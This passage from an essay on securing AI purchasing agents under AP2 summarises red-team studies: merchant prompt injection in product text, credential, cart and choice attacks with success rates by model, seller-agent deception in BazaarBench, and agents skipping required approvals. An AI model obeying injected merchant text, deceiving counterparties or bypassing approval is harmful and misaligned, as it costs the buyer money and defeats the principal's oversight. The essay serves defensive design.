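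offer in round *t* = opening + (limit − opening) × (*t*/*T*)^*α*

Suppose the chair agent opens at $240 and uses this formula with four rounds and *α* = 1. Its next offers are $255, $270, $285 and $300. A seller who knows the method can calculate the ceiling from the first $15 increase alone, since $240 + 4 × $15 = $300.

In 3,000 simulated negotiations, Rani trained three kinds of prediction model to estimate the limit from the offers. Their estimates were off by no more than 5% of the range of possible limits in 82% to 83% of cases, whereas always guessing the average would be that close about 10% of the time. When Rani added random noise to the offers, with more in the early rounds, the models' accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%. The noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations take about 1.4 times as long.

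The simulation probably makes both the problem and the remedy look simpler than they are. Its offers came from the formula above, so they followed a regular pattern that an attacker could learn. The simulated attacker only watched, whereas a real seller can choose its own offers to test the agent. Rani also measures success by dividing the final price by the limit, and reports that noise raised this ratio from 0.890 to 0.908. For a buyer, a higher ratio means paying more, so with a $300 ceiling the price would rise from $267 to about $272 a chair.

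Adding noise to offers also conflicts with a hard price ceiling. If the limit is $300 and code lowers every higher random offer to $300, offers cluster at exactly $300 and reveal the limit. Rani's formal privacy guarantee therefore assumes a cut-off at a public figure at or above the limit. If that figure is above the limit, the agent might offer $310, and the firm's price check would have to block it.

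The chair buyer can avoid most of this by having code base the offers on the list price and a target of $245, without using the $300 ceiling. The offers would then be the same whether the ceiling was $300 or $340, and the seller could learn nothing about it until the price reached $300.

### What refusals reveal

At that point the agent has to refuse, and the refusal can leak the ceiling in several ways. The first is through the error message. If the policy engine blocks an attempt to accept $305 and returns "denied: 305 exceeds the maximum of 300", the model now has the figure the firm withheld from it and may repeat it to Alder as an explanation. The engine should return only "denied" and record the reason where only the purchasing manager can read it.

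The second is the price at which refusals stop. If the agent accepts any price that passes the check, Alder can ask for $320, $315, $310 and $305, be refused each time, and then sell at $300, the firm's ceiling. The code therefore needs a separate rule for accepting offers. If that rule currently accepts nothing above $265, the agent refuses $300 and $305 in the same way, and Alder can't tell which refusal came from the ceiling.

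Response time can also reveal whether the model or the policy engine refused an offer. Rani lists timing among the things a counterparty can observe. If the model takes ten seconds to turn down $290 but the policy engine rejects $305 instantly with a standard sentence, the seller can tell where the engine took over. The firm can give all refusals the same delay and wording. It should also keep requests for the manager's approval out of the conversation, because "I'd have to ask about that" shows where the agent's authority ends.

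Some refusals reveal that a secret exists. If the agent says "I can't discuss our deadline," Alder learns that there is a deadline. Revealing that there is a ceiling matters little, since every seller assumes that a buyer has one. The PrincipalBench instructions that Liu tested tell the model to decline without naming the subject.

### Limits shown to a verifier

A firm that puts its ceiling in a signed mandate has to show it to whoever checks the mandate. Under AP2, that can include the seller, if the seller is also the credential provider.

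A zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could in principle hide the figure. The firm could prove that an $11,600 order is within its signed limit, and the verifier would learn only that the order is permitted. Rani's insurance example assumes such a proof, but the insurer can still estimate the budget from the offers.

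More simply, the firm can use a credential provider that is independent of the seller, or its manager can approve the finished deal directly. In the second case, the mandate states the deal's price and needs no ceiling.

### Promises in conversation

An agent may also say things that the seller relies on, such as promising to order another 400 chairs next year. Alder might also promise free repairs. The firm's main protection is a rule that only a signed, structured offer binds either side. Under that rule, the promise to buy more chairs creates no order, because no signed offer contains it.

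The rule also cancels promises in the firm's favour. In an example conversation from He and colleagues, two people bargain over a used television listed at $275. The seller offers $245 with free delivery, the buyer asks for $225 with delivery, and the seller agrees. The formal offer that follows contains only the price, $225. If only that offer counts, the buyer has no right to delivery. So an agent that negotiates free repairs has to get them into a field of the signed offer. If the mandate requires free repairs, the code should not sign an offer that omits them.

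The firm can have code send a fixed notice at the start of each conversation, stating that messages are not offers and that the firm is bound only by orders signed with its key. It should repeat this in the contract. This matters because, under agency law, an agent who lacks permission can still bind a principal if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. If the firm regularly honours deals that its agent makes in chat, sellers have more reason to believe that such deals are binding despite the notice.

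### False statements

Suppose the agent falsely tells Alder that another supplier has offered $250, and Alder cuts its price to $255 to win the order. Every field in the signed order is correct. The false statement appears only in the messages, and the firm didn't promise anything.

The rule about signed offers determines only which promises are part of the contract, so it may not protect the firm if the agent makes a false statement in conversation. In many legal systems, someone who entered a contract because of a false statement of fact can cancel it or claim compensation, even if the statement isn't a term of the contract. Clauses that exclude this liability often have limited effect, particularly for deliberate lies. It is less clear how a court would treat a false statement that a model generated and no employee intended.

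In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, even though the correct policy was elsewhere on the site. The passenger was a consumer, so a business seller might not get the same result. Still, the case shows why a firm shouldn't assume it can disown its agent's messages.

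Code can check a factual claim if the firm has written the claim in advance and stored the facts behind it:

```
"We have a lower quote."         send only if  lowest_valid_quote < current_offer
"We can pay within 10 days."     send only if  mandate.fast_payment = "yes"
```

The model picks a sentence, and the code sends it only if its condition holds. This works only if the model can't add facts of its own, and that restriction removes much of the reason for using a language model. If the code restricted only statements and let the model ask questions freely, the model could still add facts, as in "Did you know that we've been offered $250?"

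Liu's benchmark has a method for detecting false claims to the counterparty that uses a model as judge, but Liu reports no results from it. A firm that lets its agent write freely should therefore measure false claims in its own conversations. It can also have someone review the messages before an order goes out. Unlike a leaked ceiling, a false statement can still be corrected before the seller relies on it to sign.

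## Choosing among deals that all pass the checks

Suppose Alder offers both permitted chairs, the K1 at $255 and the M4 at $295, each with a 36-month warranty and on-time delivery. An order for 40 of either chair passes every check, so the model decides whether the firm spends $10,200 on K1s or $11,800 on M4s.

Decisions like this one make up the model's residual discretion. For the chair buyer, they include:

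- which permitted chair to order, and from which approved supplier
- whether to believe Alder when it writes that the K1 is going out of production
- how much more to pay for a better armrest or a longer warranty
- when to accept an offer, keep bargaining or walk away

Alder gains nothing by persuading the model to pay $305, because code blocks the order. But if the M4 costs Alder $12 more to supply than the K1, persuading the model to switch to the M4 earns Alder another $28 per chair, or $1,120 on the order. A seller who can't break a limit will therefore try to influence the choices it allows. Code that checks only the order can't detect manipulation, since honest advice can produce the same valid order for 40 M4s.

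### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, January 2026) appears to be the first red-team study of AP2, meaning one in which researchers attack the system to find its weaknesses. The researchers built an AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a merchant hid instructions in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted, which never happened in ten trials with honest descriptions. In a separate test, a malicious user got the agent to expose another customer's data in two of ten trials.

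None of this broke AP2's cryptography. The study used one shopping request and one model, measured rankings instead of completed purchases, and tested no defence.

A larger study followed in September. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran AP2's published sample code unchanged, with fictional users and payment cards. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant who controls the text about its own products. Their attacks fall into three families:

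| Attack | What it alters | Trials | Success on default models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential attack | Whose payment methods the agent looks up | 50 | 90% |
| Cart attack | The items, prices or payee in the signed cart | 50 | 56% |
| Choice attack | Which of the displayed products the agent recommends | 90 | 73.3% |

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) is a benchmark with 264 attack cases against web agents. It includes similar harms to users, namely disclosure of personal or financial information, order tampering and unintended purchases.

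The credential and cart attacks give the agent instructions, which a model can learn to refuse when they come from a merchant. The choice attack instead gives it a factual claim, for example about a product's availability, and the agent itself concludes that it should choose the more expensive product.

The success rates are for a well-prepared attacker. The researchers reworded their attacks over three rounds, and success rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the credential attack and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the cart attack. Each trial allowed only one attempt, whereas a seller in a negotiation can try again in the next message. The figures also come from different default models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the credential and cart attacks and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for the choice attack. The older model followed the choice attack only 23.3% of the time.

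### Comparing the cart with the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a separate defence for each attack. For the credential attack, they stop the agent from naming the account. The agent supplies only the current session's ID, and the credential provider's software identifies the logged-in user and returns a single-use token for one cart and one merchant.

For the cart attack, code on the buyer's side saves the ID, unit price and currency of every product the merchant displays. It later accepts a cart only if all of these hold:

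- Every line matches a saved product at its saved price.
- The quantity is no more than the user requested.
- The currency matches the one displayed.
- The total equals the sum of the lines.

Tax and shipping can pass as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user authorised them. Another check requires the payee to be the storefront that displayed the product, so the user doesn't have to name a payee in advance. For a negotiation, the saved price would have to be the seller's latest signed offer, because the listed price is only where the bargaining starts.

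These checks rejected all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests, and the researchers report no false alarms. Because the checks compare identifiers and add up numbers, an attacker can't get past them by rephrasing. The researchers also built a scanner that looks for suspicious text, but 79% of the cart attacks got past it after language models reworded them to avoid it.

Louck and colleagues also tested two ordinary AP2 constraints, a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount, on manipulated purchases from 27 model versions:

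| What the attack changed | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price rejected all of them |
| An extra item, with the total unchanged | 597 | The same ceiling passed all of them |
| A more expensive product | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, but a generous budget would not |

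The payee list is worth having even on platforms that don't use AP2. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) documents 33 structural flaws in three live platforms. In its opening example, an agent reads a service's description and sends the user's payment to an attacker's address.

The 597 extra items show why a ceiling can't replace a check on the contents of an order. Comparing the cart with the listing catches them. AP2's line-item constraint should catch them too, but this test didn't include that constraint, and the merchant is the one who enforces it.

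None of these comparisons stops the choice attack. Louck and colleagues applied their structural checks to 68 carts that the attack had influenced, and the checks rejected none. The code was working correctly, because each cart contained a displayed product at its displayed price. Likewise, an order for 40 M4s at $295 matches Alder's offer exactly, regardless of what Alder said to win the order.

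### Differences between models

The choice attack succeeded against every Google model in the study, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 versions. It succeeded 41.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In its replies, Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product.

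A larger model was not necessarily safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the attack in 61.9% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first seemed to resist every attack, but only because a limit on output length had cut off its replies before it named a product. A firm that runs its own tests could easily mistake cut-off replies for resistance too.

The researchers also tried Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the manipulative claim in all eight trials when they pasted the claim into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when the assistant read it on a web page. The samples are small, but the recommendation didn't change in any of the 12 control trials without the claim. A negotiating agent gets most of the seller's text from outside the principal's chat, so a filter on what the principal types would help little.

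Bansal and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in October 2025. In their simulated market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or prompt injections. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted manipulation in most conditions. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were more vulnerable, and prompt injections often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

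Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed the choice attack 55.1% of the time in Louck and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that a fake award leaves the cheaper product available, whereas a claim about stock seems to rule it out. The studies differ in other ways too, but resistance to one kind of sales pressure is weak evidence of resistance to another.

Agents in the simulated market also chose badly without any manipulation. All the models chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. Alder might therefore win the order just by replying first.

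### What a sales claim is worth in money

A success rate shows how often a claim changes the agent's choice, but not how much more the buyer pays. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the second quantity. They gave a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added one sales sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product at a price premium of *g*, then:

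price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ 1/2

The researchers ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. These are some of the results for headphones:

| Sentence added to the product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
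| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

If one of two equivalent chairs is priced at $255, a 12.9% effect would let the other seller charge about $288, which is below the firm's $300 ceiling. A 21.4% effect would raise that price to about $310, but the ceiling stops the seller at $300. The price check therefore limits how much a seller can earn from a persuasive sentence.

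These percentages are rough. For the 12.9% result, estimates for individual product pairs ranged from 10% to more than 26%, and the researchers didn't instruct the model to look for the lowest price. The effects don't all show bad judgement. The researchers treated every claim as true, and a reasonable buyer might pay more for a product that experts recommend. But the two sentences about returns state the same fact, and GPT-4o still accepted a 22.3% higher price for the more positive wording.

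### Bounded damage and frequent manipulation

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that constraints bound the damage. The choice attack's 73.3% success rate is consistent with that claim, because it measures how often a seller changes the agent's choice, not how much each change can cost.

For the chairs, the most expensive permitted order costs $12,000 and Alder's K1 offer costs $10,200, so a manipulated choice can cost the firm up to $1,800. A firm that placed 20 such orders a year, each with its own budget, could lose up to $36,000 without any order breaking a rule.

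Louck and colleagues identify two cases where the bound doesn't apply. The agent looks up payment methods before any cart exists, so no constraint in a mandate can limit that lookup. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no constraints, which leaves the user's approval as the main protection.

### Using a more resistant model

The easiest way to reduce the losses inside the bound is to use a model that is hard for sellers to influence. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Claude Opus 5 would have cut the choice attack's success rate from 73.3% to 1.2%. The firm might pay more per model call, but the difference hardly matters on a $10,000 order.

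Even at a success rate as low as 1.2%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.988²⁰, or about 21%. The true rate could also be higher, since the 95% confidence interval runs up to 6.5%. A seller who knew the firm used Opus 5 might succeed more often by tailoring its wording to that model, which the researchers don't report doing.

The firm also cannot reliably identify a resistant model without testing it. Louck and colleagues found both resistant and vulnerable models from the same vendor. In a smaller test of the credential attack, with 20 trials per model, one open Google model leaked data in 5% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 95%. A new version can also be worse than the one it replaces, as the newer of the two Flash-Lite models was on the choice attack. The firm should therefore repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

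### Adding a second model as judge

The firm could have another model review each purchase before the order goes out. Louck and colleagues put the cost of one published system of this kind at about a dollar per thousand requests. They consider model-based review too slow and expensive for a payment company that handles every transaction. For a firm buying 40 chairs, though, the cost is trivial.

The bigger problem is that both models may make the same mistake, as when two models read a contract. If Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses the chairs, GPT-5.5 reviews the choice, and each is as easy to influence as in the choice-attack test, a seller would get past both about 28% of the time (0.671 × 0.411), assuming their errors are independent. If every claim that fooled GPT-5.5 also fooled Gemini, the seller would succeed 41% of the time. Nobody measured these models as a pair, and GPT-5.5 might do better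 or worse as a reviewer than as a shopper.

The order of the options can also bias a judge. In Buecheler and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of all trials, and in about 65% when the sales sentence had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product about 97% of the time. If testers swap the order in half the trials, a model that always picks the first option chooses each product 50% of the time and looks neutral. The firm should have the judge compare the chairs in both orders and discard any verdict that changes.

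A stricter judge may also reject good purchases. Louck and colleagues tried software that compared the meaning of the cart with the user's request. When the request named only a product category, every cart looked rather different from it, so a setting strict enough to catch attacks also rejected many honest carts.

A judge should be harder to influence if it receives only the structured offers and the mandate, without the seller's messages. It could detect that the agent had chosen a chair costing $40 more than another permitted one, although ordinary code can make that comparison too.

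### Checking the seller's claims

Many manipulated choices depend on a claim that somebody could verify. If Alder writes that the manufacturer has discontinued the K1, the firm can check the manufacturer's website or ask another supplier. Code can check the claim if the firm has a trusted data source with a field for that fact.

Sometimes the easiest way to test a supplier's claim that it is out of stock is to place the order. If Alder has signed an offer for the K1 but claims to have none left, the firm's software can accept the offer anyway. Alder then has to supply the chairs or refuse, and if it refuses, the software can move on to the next offer. This takes some time, but the model doesn't have to decide whether Alder is telling the truth.

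Claims about quality cost more to check. Suppose Alder says the M4 will last twice as long as the K1, and the firm would pay the extra $1,600 if that were true. If there is a 25% chance that the claim is false and the M4 is worth no more than the K1, the firm's expected loss from believing Alder is $400, so it should be willing to spend up to $400 on a test that would settle the question. The same test would rarely be worthwhile for a $200 purchase.

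False claims may be common even when nobody is attacking the buyer's model. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as traders in simulated second-hand markets, each with 100 AI traders, and recorded which items each trader owned and their original condition. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals were completed even though the item was unavailable or the seller had overstated its condition. When the researchers told the sellers to exploit others, the share rose to 33.4% on average and 55.5% for GPT-5.4.

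Buyers in that market could inspect an item at a meeting, but they had no inspection step for shipped goods. The chair buyer has the same problem, which is another reason to withhold payment until the chairs have reached its warehouse and passed inspection.

Honest sellers also lose when agents act on claims that nobody checks. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which studies how agents choose among software tools, observes that unverifiable descriptions can make a whole catalogue uninformative. An honest supplier of longer-lasting chairs would then have no way to stand out from a supplier that only claims to sell them.

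Verification also can't correct a preference for one true sentence over another. Both statements about returns in Buecheler and colleagues' test would pass a fact check. To remove that influence, the firm would have to withhold such sentences from whatever makes the choice, and it might lose useful information.

### Letting code choose

The firm can go further and take the choice away from the model. The simplest rule is to buy the cheapest offer that meets every requirement:

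```
offers = every signed offer that passes the mandate's checks
if offers is empty
   then buy nothing and refer
   otherwise accept the offer with the lowest total
```

This rule would have selected the cheaper product in all 68 manipulated cases, if the code worked from the products the merchant displayed. The rule doesn't use the seller's claims about those products.

However, a cheapest-offer rule can choose badly if it lacks relevant facts. Bansal and colleagues compared their agents with several simple rules for choosing a business. By definition, the best possible result in their market came from choosing the cheapest business that offered everything the customer wanted. When the rule had menus and prices but no information on amenities such as outdoor seating, agents using most of the commercial models did better, because they could ask about amenities. For the chairs, a cheapest-offer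 rule is therefore suitable only if every feature the firm needs has a field.

The model must not control which offers reach the code. If Alder convinces the agent not to request a price for the K1, the code will choose the cheapest M4 and appear to have worked correctly. The firm's software should send a standard request for both chairs to all three suppliers and wait until a set date for replies. This also removes the advantage of replying first, although an early offer may expire while the software waits.

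Code can also handle more offers than a model, since a program that sorts signed offers by price gains from a longer list. In the simulated market, increasing the number of search results that customers' agents received from three to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The cheapest permitted chair is not always the best value. If the firm would pay more for a longer warranty, it can put that preference into a formula:

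adjusted price = price − $1 × (warranty months − 36)

Suppose Alder now offers the M4 with a 60-month warranty. At $295, its adjusted price is $271, so the K1 at $255 still wins. At $275, the adjusted price falls to $251 and the M4 wins. The firm should cap the number of months that count, or a supplier could win by offering a 30-year warranty that it doesn't expect to be in business to honour.

Someone still has to decide that an extra month is worth $1, but the firm can do this before Alder can influence the decision, and code will apply it consistently. A model might not apply it consistently, since the final deals in Cosentino and colleagues' experiments followed the opening price more closely than the agents' own priorities.

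Like a price check or a fixed menu, a formula doesn't account for anything the firm left out. For a routine purchase of a product the firm knows well, that seems an acceptable tradeoff for preventing the seller from influencing the choice. It is a bad tradeoff when the firm is buying something for the first time and doesn't yet know which features matter.

The agent needs a separate rule for when to walk away. Once the firm holds a valid signed offer for the K1 at $255, code can reject any higher price for the same chair on the same terms, so the maximum price falls as better offers arrive. Alder then can't persuade the agent to accept $290 by claiming that nobody else will sell for less.

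### Asking before paying more

The firm can let the agent choose an offer, rather than force it to take the cheapest, and have code report when it picks a more expensive one. Louck and colleagues propose this as a defense against the choice attack. Their software finds the cheapest product that meets the user's stated requirements and asks the user to confirm any purchase that costs more.

The software flagged all 68 manipulated purchases, but this was nearly guaranteed because the attack always promoted a more expensive product. It would not flag a poor product at the lowest price or an accessory bundled under the same stock number.

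The researchers also tried 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. The software asked for confirmation in all 16 cases where the user had stated no budget. It never asked in the other eight, because it treats a stated budget as permission to spend up to that amount.

Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing protection. This seems true only when the promoted product costs more than the budget. The chair mandate has a $300 ceiling, so under this rule the software would let the agent buy the M4 at $295 without asking anyone.

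The chair buyer should therefore keep two figures, the ceiling and a margin above the cheapest qualifying offer. If the margin is $10 a chair and the K1 is available at $255, the code would let the agent order an M4 at $262 but would send an order at $295 to the purchasing manager.

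## When the decision returns to the principal

Once code can send an order to the purchasing manager, a check has three possible results instead of two. The agent may accept some deals alone, must ask about others, and may never accept the rest. For the chairs, with `price` meaning the total divided by the quantity, the rules could be:

```
refuse  if  price > 300
        or  spent + pending + total > 12,000
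        or  warranty_months < 36
        or  latest_arrival > deliver_by
        or  auto_renewal = "yes"
```

ask     if  a required field is missing
        or  the contract is not an approved text
        or  the supplier or product is not on its list
        or  price > 265
        or  price > cheapest_qualifying_price + 10

accept  otherwise
```

With the K1 available from Alder at $255, this is what happens to some other offers:

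| Offer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M4 from Alder at $262 | Accept | $7 above the cheapest qualifying offer |
| M4 from Alder at $295 | Ask | Above $265, and $40 above the cheapest |
| K1 from an unlisted seller at $250 | Ask | New supplier |
| K1 from Alder at $250, with one clause changed | Ask | Contract text |
| K1 from Alder at $305 | Refuse | Above the ceiling |
| K1 from Alder at $240, with a service plan that renews | Refuse | Automatic renewal |

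The refusals run first, so the manager never hears about the $305 offer. If the agent could ask about it, a seller would have a reason to keep pushing past $300. The firm can still raise its ceiling by signing a new mandate, but a seller's message can't start that process. An offer with no total or no named seller goes back to the seller, because the manager would have nothing definite to approve.

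People seem to want an agent to check with them before many purchases. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, 15 people played shoppers with given profiles and decided how far an agent could go in 270 cases, choosing between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". Most of their answers were "confirm first". The cases varied in how well the product information settled the shopper's main concern, whether the purchase could be undone, how the price compared with the shopper's limit, and whether there was time pressure.

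The participants often disagreed, so a vendor can't set one threshold for everybody. After seeing 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple learning program predicted the others with a median score of 0.79 out of 1, but what it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. A firm could use a program like this to suggest thresholds for the manager to confirm.

### Who triggers the question

If the model decides when to ask the manager, this check is least reliable when a seller has misled the model, which is when the firm most needs it. A seller who has convinced the model that $295 is a bargain can also convince it that the manager has no time for questions. Even without much pressure, models in Liu's benchmark skipped a required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes.

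In *Preference Is Not Permission*, each of 16 models had to report whether the product information was missing, conflicting or sufficient. Models went ahead with purchases even after reporting it missing, so recognising a problem didn't reliably lead them to ask the principal. They also varied widely when the only unusual feature was that the seller had no ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro never went ahead without asking, two Gemini 2.5 models did in 23% and 27% of cases, and the models most inclined to buy did in 93% to 100%. Code that checked the firm's supplier register would refer every unlisted seller to the principal.

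Code should therefore trigger the question wherever a field allows it, as in the five `ask` rules above. Some warning signs have no field, and only the model can notice them:

- The seller's story is inconsistent. Alder claims the K1 is out of production, then offers 60 of them for next month.
- The seller makes an unusual request, such as the name of whoever approves payments, or a move to another chat service.
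- The seller proposes something the mandate never considered, such as taking away the old chairs for free.
- The agent comes across a fact that makes the mandate itself look wrong, such as a safety recall of the K1.

If the model misses one of these, the fields alone determine the outcome of the deal. Missing the offer to remove the old chairs costs the firm a few hundred dollars. Missing the recall could leave it with 40 chairs it can't use, which the price limits wouldn't prevent. If a miss would be expensive and a reliable data source exists, the firm should turn the warning sign into a field, for example by having code look up each product in a recall database.

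The firm should set the range of deals the model can accept alone as if the model would never refer a deal to the manager on its own initiative. If a fair price is $240, a seller who controls the model can get at most 40 × ($265 − $240) = $1,000 extra without involving the manager, provided the goods and terms are right. A firm that finds this too much should lower the $265 threshold rather than count on the model to flag suspicious deals. The model can still help by sending the manager deals that code would have accepted, but it must not be able to cancel a referral that code has triggered.

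### When a question is worth the manager's time

The firm should ask when the expected loss from not asking is greater than the cost of the manager's attention:

probability of a bad deal × loss if it is bad > cost of asking

At the $300 ceiling, the firm could overpay by up to $2,400. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected loss is $120. Asking a manager who costs $60 an hour takes fifteen minutes, or $15. Delay can add to the cost. If waiting a day creates a 10% chance of losing the K1 at $255 and having to buy it elsewhere at $262, which would add $280 to the order, the expected cost of delay is $28. The total cost of asking is then $43, still well below $120, so asking is clearly worthwhile.

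Asking the manager before buying a $60 desk lamp is not worthwhile. A 5% chance of losing the whole price is an expected loss of $3, while asking costs $15. Over 200 such purchases a year, the firm would expect to lose $600 if the agent never asked, but would spend $3,000 if it asked every time. A monthly list of small orders would take perhaps $180 of the manager's time a year and could reveal a bad pattern, though only after the money was gone.

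The loss in the formula is the amount the firm can't recover. If the firm can return the lamp for $8 in postage, the possible loss is closer to $8 than $60. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let AI assistants do, recommends stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

The probability of a bad deal is hard to estimate from past orders. Suppose 3 of the firm's last 100 orders turned out badly. That 3% comes from sellers who mostly weren't trying to deceive the agent. A seller who finds wording that deceives the model can reuse it on every order, and the rate then jumps. If the seller also works out that the agent asks the principal about deals above $265, it will aim for $264, so bad deals will collect just below the threshold and past orders will understate the risk there. The model shouldn't estimate the probability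 for each deal either, because the seller's text can lower the estimate.

A firm can set its thresholds by the possible loss instead, using a probability it has chosen beforehand:

| Assumed chance of a bad deal | Smallest loss worth a $15 question |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1,500 |
| 5% | $300 |
| 25% | $60 |
| 100% | $15 |

The last row is the worst case, in which a seller fully controls the model. Few firms would want to ask about everything that could lose them $15. But a firm might reasonably use 5% for a supplier it has dealt with for years and 25% for a seller it has never met, since code can tell the two apart.

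### What the manager has to see

Asking the manager to approve a deal helps only if the screen shows enough to recognise a bad one. However, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent security designs, found that most approval prompts in working products showed a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. A purchasing manager would learn just as little about a deal from the prompt "Accept offer 7731?"

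The agent's own summary is a poor substitute. The agent may have misread or misstated the offer, as agents sometimes did in Liu's tests, and a model that a seller has persuaded will pass the persuasion on. Code should therefore build the screen from the signed offer and the firm's own records:

```
APPROVE THIS ORDER?

Seller            Alder Seating (approved supplier)
Order             40 × M4, new
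Total             $11,800, or $295 a chair
Why you are asked $40 a chair above the cheapest qualifying offer
Passed over       40 × K1, Alder Seating, $10,200
                  same warranty, same delivery date
Contract          approved text, no changes
If it goes wrong  returns within 30 days, firm pays the freight
Offer valid until Friday 17:00

Agent's comment, not verified:
"The M4 should last twice as long."

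[ Approve ]   [ Reject ]   [ Change ]
```

The line about the K1 matters most because the M4 order looks sensible without it. Code has to draw that comparison from the offers it has stored, since a manipulated agent could leave the K1 out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the broader point that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. If an agent has split a purchase into four orders of ten chairs, the fourth looks harmless unless the screen also shows the first three.

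Seller-written text can mislead a manager as well as a model. A product title could read "M4 (price agreed with your finance team)". The screen should take product and company names from the firm's register and keep free text in a marked area, as with the agent's comment above. It should also avoid steering the manager's answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that people asked for consent too often may pay less attention to further prompts, so its prompts describe the action without recommending approval.

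The approve, reject and modify buttons follow a suggestion in the handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In a negotiation, a modified order is a new proposal, so the seller has to agree to it and code has to rerun every check.

Approval must cover only the deal on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action a person approves differs from the one the software carries out. To prevent this, the manager's signature can include a hash of the order, as it does when a user approves a finished deal on AP2's Trusted Surface. Code then releases only that order. This also stops a seller from getting a deal through by writing "your manager has cleared $295", because the agent can't go ahead without a signature that code can verify.

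### Approval fatigue

The asking rule assumed that the manager catches every bad deal. The best recent evidence on this comes from coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

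Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also reports a controlled test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

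The test has limits as evidence about purchasing. The testers had no code of their own at stake, whereas a purchasing manager answers for the order. Anthropic was also making the case for its own alternative, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the figures show how much the value of asking depends on attention. If *d* is the share of bad deals the manager catches, the rule becomes:

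probability × loss × *d* > cost of asking

For the chairs, the left side is $120 × *d*, so a $15 question is worth asking only if the manager catches more than 12.5% of bad deals. Asking saves $16.32 if the manager catches 13.6% of them, slightly more than it costs, but only $6 if the manager catches 5%.

Heavy prompting also leads people to switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and human review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative.

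People seem to pay more attention when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A mandate is much like a plan, so the manager's review may be most useful before the negotiation starts. Similarly, when the user will be away, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it believes it should buy and the user to confirm this before leaving.

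The firm can also limit the number of questions. If the manager can spare half an hour a day and each question takes 15 minutes, the rules should produce about two a day. If they produce ten, the firm can have its lawyer approve more contract texts or add reliable suppliers to the list. Either change reduces the number of questions without giving the model more discretion over price.
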